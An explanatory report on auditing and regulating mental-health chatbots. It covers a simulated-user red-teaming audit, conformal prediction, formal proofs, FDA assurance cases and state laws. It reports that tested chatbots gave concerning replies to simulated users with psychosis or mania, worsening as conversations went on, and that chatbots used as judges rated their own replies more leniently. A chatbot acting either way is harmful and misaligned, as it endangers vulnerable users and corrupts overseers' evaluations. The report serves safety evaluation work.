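Researchers can't ethically leave people in crisis with a chatbot to find out how it fails, so many simulate the people instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SIM-VAIL. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting reassurance or getting permission for something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine general-purpose chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. It was told to stay in character and draw out a safety failure. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of risk, including how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was overall.

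Among simulated users with a vulnerability, the chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with those who had psychosis or mania, and least concerning with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It grew worse as conversations went on. Simulated users with the same six aims but no vulnerability drew out much less of this behaviour. Newer versions of a chatbot usually did better than older ones, except for Grok.

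In one experiment, researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more on a ten-point scale and replaced it with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The effect is small, but it didn't fade significantly over those turns. This supports checking replies before the user sees them.

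The evidence that the model judge can stand in for clinicians is mixed. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The judge's ratings correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a second clinician. That conclusion is fair, and 0.49 may understate how good the judge is. If two doctors correlate at only 0.41, even a judge that matched their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with any one of them at only about √0.41 = 0.64.

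However, doctors who agree this poorly are a weak standard. Six were general practitioners, three had no specialty, one was an anaesthetist and 17 didn't give a specialty, so there may have been no psychiatrist among them. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, also rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely (intraclass correlation 0.73), but he had helped design the study.

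Before calculating the correlations, the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating to remove differences in how strict the doctors were. The correlations therefore show whether the judge and the doctors ranked exchanges similarly, but not whether they would set the same threshold between safe and harmful. A developer needs such a threshold to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

A judge can also favour its own model. When the researchers used four of the tested chatbots as judges, each tended to give its own replies lower scores for concern than the other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, score of the nine chatbots (1.02, with GPT-5 second at 3.02), but it also played the users in that audit, and another Claude model was the judge. When GPT-5 was both user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the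 two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different judges and conversations.

The doctors rated 80% of the simulated users' messages they reviewed as broadly plausible or better, though a plausible message may still be one that few patients send. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the simulated users as approximations of clinical presentations that have not been calibrated against real patients. As in TherapyProbe, the aim was to find failures, so the scores are better suited to comparing chatbots under the same pressure than to estimating failure rates in ordinary use. They can also show which kinds of user a chatbot handles badly. The team tested the models without the safeguards that a consumer product may add.

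### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels for each input instead of a single label, and the method guarantees how often these sets contain the true label.

Suppose a developer has 99 messages that have trusted labels and were not used to train the classifier. The developer scores each message as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7, as the threshold. For a new message, the set contains every label whose score is at most 0.7, or whose probability is at least 30%. If the classifier gives "no risk" 80% and "risk" 20%, the set is {no risk}. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the set contains both, and a person could take over.

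The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new message and the 99 old ones could have come in any order with equal probability. The new message's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *X* for the message, *Y* for its true label and *C*(*X*) for the set, this gives

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted error rate, here 0.1. (In randomised smoothing, α is the chance of a false certificate.) The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, which will simply return both labels more often.

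The conformal prediction guarantee is an average over messages, so a system can meet it while missing every crisis. If 1% of messages are crises, a system that never includes "risk" in its prediction sets can still cover 99% of messages, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) criticises descriptions of the method as "personalized" for a related reason. Some versions give guarantees for groups of patients, but none gives one for an individual patient.

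A developer can set a separate threshold for each class, so that the guarantee holds for crises by themselves. To guarantee that at most 0.1% of crisis messages get a set without "risk", the developer needs at least 999 crisis messages for calibration. With fewer, the developer can keep the guarantee only by putting "risk" in every set.

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard method to real clinical text. GPT-4o read the notes from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. All the patients had acute kidney failure. The study used 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing. About half the records came from patients who died. The target was 90%.

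| | Died | Survived | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set contains the true outcome | 99.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| The set contains only one outcome | 45.8% | 20.1% | 32.9% |

The method met its target, but two-thirds of the sets contained both outcomes, death and survival. Such a set is always correct but gives a doctor no information. Among survivors, 20.1% had a set with only one outcome, and 18.9% had a set that left out the true outcome. No set was empty, so every set that left out survival contained only death. About 94% of the one-outcome sets for survivors therefore wrongly predicted death.

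In the full group of patients, only 19.3% died. At that death rate, if the rates for each outcome stayed the same, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true outcome) would fall to about 85%, and about 61% of the one-outcome sets would be wrong. Only the mix of patients would differ. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues recommend considering separate thresholds for each outcome.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital will usually calibrate once and use the same threshold for many patients. In their test on images of tissue, with a target of 90% and only ten calibration cases, 19% of calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, but the problem disappeared with 200 cases. The expected figure for ten cases is about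 20%, because the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that all ten lie in the lowest 85% of possible scores is 0.85^10.

### When the data change

Exchangeability fails if the new patients differ from the old ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in either the images or the mix of diagnoses can break the guarantee. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) uses tables of patient data to predict kidney disease. Its target was 90% coverage, and coverage was as high as 97% on the original data but only 22% to 25% on patients from another source. The paper recommends monitoring coverage as a warning signal, but this works only after someone has established the new patients' true diagnoses.

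*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) tests a related method on facts extracted from medical text. The method accepts a fact only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, which the researchers choose to limit the share of accepted facts that are wrong. On official drug labels, 2.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions were wrong, so with a limit of 5% the method could accept all of them. On radiology reports, about 20% were wrong, and with the same limit the method rejected everything. If a developer used the drug-label threshold on the radiology reports and it accepted everything there too, about one in five accepted facts would be wrong. Some of the difference in error rates comes from stricter scoring on the reports, where an extraction had to match a physician's annotation exactly.

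With a 10% limit on the share of facts accepted from the reports that could be wrong, the method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 19.6% of Llama-4-Maverick's. In the test half, between 12% and 13% of the accepted facts were wrong, slightly over the limit. This small excess is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the lowest threshold that met the limit on the calibration half, with no margin for chance. When they set thresholds by type of fact, the method rejected every finding that the models had marked as uncertain. Much of what people write about suicide is similarly uncertain.

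*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that looks for possible HIV infection. The system decides a case only if the note passes a conformal test and is close enough to familiar notes. The second check can catch notes in an unfamiliar style, but not a familiar phrase that has acquired a new meaning.

The definition of a correct label can also change. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, used conformal methods to produce sets of draft X-ray reports, aiming for at least 70% of sets to contain an acceptable report. They calibrated the methods with a program that compares reports automatically, then had radiologists judge the results. One method reached 67% to 68% with about five drafts per set, a shortfall that could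 be due to chance with only 97 cases. Another method exceeded the target, but only by returning nearly all ten available drafts. The program's scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts, so a guarantee in terms of those scores gave little support for any claim about clinical quality.

### Proof and test after an update

A model update and a new group of patients affect each kind of evidence differently:

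| Evidence | What it assumes | After a model update | With new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about rules | The facts are right and the code matches the formulas | Holds if the rules stay the same | Holds, though the rules may not suit these patients |
| Proof about a region of vectors | The region represents the intended sentences | Needs a new proof if the network changes | Holds, but may cover fewer of their sentences |
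| Measured miss rate | Test messages resemble future ones and have the right labels | Needs a new test | Needs a new sample |
| Conformal guarantee | Old and new messages are exchangeable | Needs recalibration | Needs recalibration |
| Audit with simulated users | The users and the judge resemble real ones | Needs a rerun | Needs new profiles |

A fair retest after an update needs crisis messages that nobody has used for training or tuning. If the developer trains the new version on the messages that the old one missed and then tests it on those same messages, the measured miss rate will be lower than the true rate. Each round of corrections leaves fewer unused messages for later tests.

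A proof about the tool's rules can be combined with a test of its classifier. Suppose a solver has proved that every flagged message leads to a reply with a crisis number, and the classifier has flagged all of 3,000 independent crisis messages. If the running code matches the proved rules, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such messages will get a reply without the number. Testing the whole tool on the same 3,000 messages would support the same claim, but the developer would have to repeat that test after every change to the rules, whereas with the proof they would only have to rerun the solver.

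After release, false alarms are fairly easy to count, because staff can review the flags. Misses are much harder to find. In the 10,000-message example, the 9,410 unflagged messages include five crises, so a reviewer reading them at random would find about one missed crisis per 1,900 messages. Reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold would probably turn up misses faster, but it would overlook crises that the classifier labelled "no risk" with high confidence.

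## What does a formal proof add to the evidence regulators ask for?

Companies that sell medical software must show regulators how they specified and tested it and how they will monitor it. None of the main standards and rules requires a formal proof. A developer can still offer one as evidence that the software meets a written requirement, but it replaces only a small part of the testing and clinical evidence that regulators expect.

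### Current standards and rules

The international standard IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software. Manufacturers have to write down the software's requirements, verify that the software meets them, control versions and assess the effect of every change. The standard's rules are stricter for software whose failure could cause serious harm. It leaves the choice of verification method largely to the manufacturer, so a proof is acceptable but has no special status.

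Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and add safeguards. They must then verify that each safeguard is in place and, separately, that it reduces the risk. A proof that every flagged message leads to a reply with 988 helps to show that the safeguard is in place, but clinical evidence is needed to show whether people who see the number are safer.

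In the United States, FDA guidance on software validation recommends objective evidence that software meets its users' needs. It treats testing as one of several verification activities, along with analysis and inspection, so a proof could also count as verification. For AI devices, the FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, describing future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The first such plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

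The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider set in advance. A measured miss rate fits that wording better than a proof does. For AI built into regulated products, these duties apply from August 2, 2028. Just and Elvevåg object in *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* (2026) that the Act sets requirements for developers but doesn't address the vulnerable position of patients.

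### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps and divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. These arguments can be "deterministic, probabilistic, or qualitative". A solver's proof would support a deterministic argument, an estimated miss rate a probabilistic one, and a clinician's opinion a qualitative one.

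Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that, according to the FDA, manufacturers' early assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. The FDA's 2014 guidance draws on its experience of reviewing such cases. It recommends tracing every hazardous situation to at least one safeguard and arguing separately that the list of hazards is complete. The argument for completeness matters for formal verification too, because no proof will cover a hazard that nobody has listed, such as a user closing the app before the reply arrives.

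The FDA also advises manufacturers to update the case throughout the pump's life, and its reviewers use data from pumps on the market to test the arguments.

### A short case for the crisis number

Suppose a developer makes a prescription chatbot for adults in the United States who have depression. The top claim is that at least 99.9% of messages that express suicide risk get a reply containing 988. It depends on several smaller claims:

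| Claim | Support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving 988 is a suitable response to these users | Published guidance and a review by clinicians | Clinical judgment |
| The written definition of risk covers the messages that should get the number | Clinicians label messages independently and settle their disagreements | Clinical judgment |
| The classifier flags at least 99.9% of risk messages | No misses in 3,000 independent crisis messages | Testing |
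| Every flagged message leads to a reply with 988 | A solver finds no violation of the rules | Proof |
| The program follows the proved rules, and the number appears on the screen | Code review and trials on real phones | Testing |
| The miss rate stays low after release | Staff read a random sample of unflagged messages | Monitoring |

The proof supports one row, and how much it adds depends on the other rows. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of risk messages, and tests show that 99.9% of flagged messages get a reply with the number, so 94.9% of all risk messages get one. Replacing those tests with a proof that every flagged message gets the reply raises the figure only to 95.0%, because the classifier causes nearly all the failures. A proof adds more when rules interact in ways that testers might overlook, for example when a daily message limit closes the session before the chatbot replies.

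The evidence in the monitoring row is weaker than it looks. If 1% of messages are crises and the classifier misses 0.1% of those, it misses one crisis per 100,000 messages. Staff who read 2,000 unflagged messages a month would almost certainly find none. If the miss rate rose to 5%, they would find about one a month. This sample could reveal a serious deterioration after some months, but it could not confirm that the classifier catches 99.9% of crises.

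The definition of risk is also open to challenge, since clinicians disagree about it. An assurance case at least records that disagreement alongside the proof that relies on the definition, so a reviewer can find it.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in mental-health devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. The main question concerned a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

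The committee wanted trials that compared the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and measured outcomes beyond PHQ-9 scores, such as daily functioning. It also wanted developers to report false-negative rates for safety events, which would include missed crises, and to begin with clinicians supervising the device. After release, it wanted them to monitor for changes in performance and for overuse. The committee did not request formal proof.

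Some suggestions in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) are easy to formalise. One is a "single tap" button that would put a patient in touch with further support, such as emergency services. A model checker could prove that the button is available on every screen, including while the chatbot is generating a reply.

The committee was more worried about an over-the-counter version that would diagnose depression by itself. Such a device would have to detect suicidality, which the FDA summary lists among the tasks current AI cannot reliably perform. For children and adolescents, the committee wanted much stronger evidence and continuous oversight by clinicians.

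### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers devices of all kinds. The agency says on its page for the paper that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

The paper outlines a way to rate risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what would happen if someone relied on a wrong output. It also describes an evaluation modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. A developer would first test the device on standard sets of questions and cases, then confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate the "final user-facing device",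 not the underlying model alone.

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the reason to examine a device's competence is that nobody can test every input it might receive. A proof can cover every input, but only for requirements that are stated exactly. The examination therefore addresses the part of the device that proofs cannot cover.

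Developers should derive the pass mark for a test from written design requirements, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds that the paper does not discuss how to write these for a device whose outputs vary. Formal specifications could help. "Every flagged message gets a reply with 988" works as a requirement, unlike "the reply is empathetic," because two reviewers with the same log will agree on whether the device met it.

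The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. It would probably be a poor trade for missed crises, because a developer can test 3,000 known crisis messages before release but may need months to find a single miss afterwards.

The comment period closed on October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. A senior FDA official has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects that the guidance could take months or years.

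### Legal duties as formulas

Several American states regulate chatbots directly. Each duty below has a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgment:

| Duty | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human (New York) | The time since the last notice | Whether the notice is clear and conspicuous |
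| Follow a protocol when a user expresses suicidal ideation (New York, California) | Whether each flagged message gets a referral | Whether the message expresses ideation |
| Do not present the AI as a therapist (Colorado, Tennessee) | Fixed phrases, such as "I am a licensed therapist" | Whether other wording gives the same impression |

The New York notice is the easiest to formalise. Let *d* be the number of hours since the chatbot last showed the notice in the current session, and count *d* as infinite before the first notice. The rule is

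□(reply → *d* ≤ 3)

where □ means "at every turn". A developer could prove this for a session of any length with a model checker that handles clocks, like the one used for the infusion pump. The formula is slightly stricter than the law, which does not require the opening notice more than once a day. It would also accept a notice in tiny grey letters.

National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* explains that Utah's law permits mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI before the first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. A chatbot can meet the first two requirements with only a login record and a clock, but the third requires a classifier that recognises the question, which is the task the R-U-A-Robot dataset was built for.

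Full compliance may not achieve the law's purpose. At the FDA meeting, committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems. He suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

### What to repeat after a change

A chatbot can change in many ways without a new version of the app. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists changes to the model, the prompts, the search for documents, the guardrails and the interface. For a safeguard with a fact extractor and solver-checked rules, the work after each change would be roughly:

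| Change | Proof about the rules | Tests | Clinical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model in the extractor | Still holds | Measure misses and false alarms again | If errors shift to a new group of users |
| New wording in the extractor's prompt | Still holds | Measure misses and false alarms again | If the wording changes what a fact means |
| New or altered rule | Run the solver again | Apply the new rule to stored facts | Yes |
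| New definition of risk | Run the solver again if a formula changes | Relabel the test messages, then measure again | Yes |
| New crisis numbers | Run the solver again if the formula names them | Test the text match and ring every number | Check that the service suits the users |

The mental-health safeguard replaced more replies mainly because its questions had been reworded, not because of new rules, and the proof was valid throughout. A new prompt may therefore not be a minor edit, even if a developer is tempted to treat it as one.

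The list of numbers can also cause trouble. Suppose a developer adds 116 123, the Samaritans' number, for British users. If the check accepts any number on the list, a reply that gives 116 123 to someone in Ohio will now pass. The requirement needs the user's country, *k*, as another input:

Risk(*m*) → HasResource(*r*, *k*)

A solver can prove that every supported country has at least one crisis line number. Someone still has to call the numbers from time to time, because a crisis line can close without any change to the software.

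Changes that the developer does not make are the hardest to manage. Many chatbots run on another company's model, which that company can update at any time. According to Covington, the FDA considers the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, and has asked which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect such updates. One simple control is to send the same few hundred test messages every day and investigate if the verdicts change. This could reveal a change but would not measure the miss rate. Lenz points out that current US quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change.

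Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should do this work. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine drift before authorising a device. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their process.

A change control plan could combine both kinds of evidence. It might allow the developer to install a new model if the solver still proves the rules, the model misses none of 3,000 previously unused crisis messages, and false alarms stay below an agreed rate. A change to the definition of risk would fall outside the plan and go back to the clinicians and the FDA.

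### Chatbots that are not medical devices

All of this applies to products that companies present as medical devices. Just and Elvevåg point out that people also discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not intended for clinical use, and that nobody has settled who is accountable if a conversation harms someone. The FDA's committee left these products out of its discussion. Covington notes that the 2026 paper also does not settle which functions count as devices.

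Whether an app counts as a wellness tool or a mental-health device depends largely on what the company says it is for. At the meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called this distinction flawed because a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. Thomas Hull, whose company makes the wellness app Ash, argued that current rules already deal with these apps' main risks. Both can be right about different users of the same app, and the developer cannot know in advance which users will become suicidal.

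State laws cover part of the gap because New York's and California's duties apply to companion chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. Nevada goes further and bans AI mental-health chatbots, but California's governor vetoed a similar ban as too broad on September 30, 2026. The state duties may not last, because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026).

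Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that five suits by families over teenagers' suicides and mental-health crises were settled in January 2026. The families alleged, among other things, that the chatbots had no clinical escalation protocols. Because the parties settled, no court decided what protocol would have been adequate.

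An assurance case for a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to write. The FDA's pump guidance starts from the intended users and the conditions of use. For a chatbot, these determine who should label the test messages, how common crises are and which phone numbers to accept. A company that tells people not to use its chatbot for care has specified neither the users nor the conditions for that use. It could still prove that every flagged message gets a crisis number, but it would not have to show a medical regulator how many crises the chatbot fails to flag.
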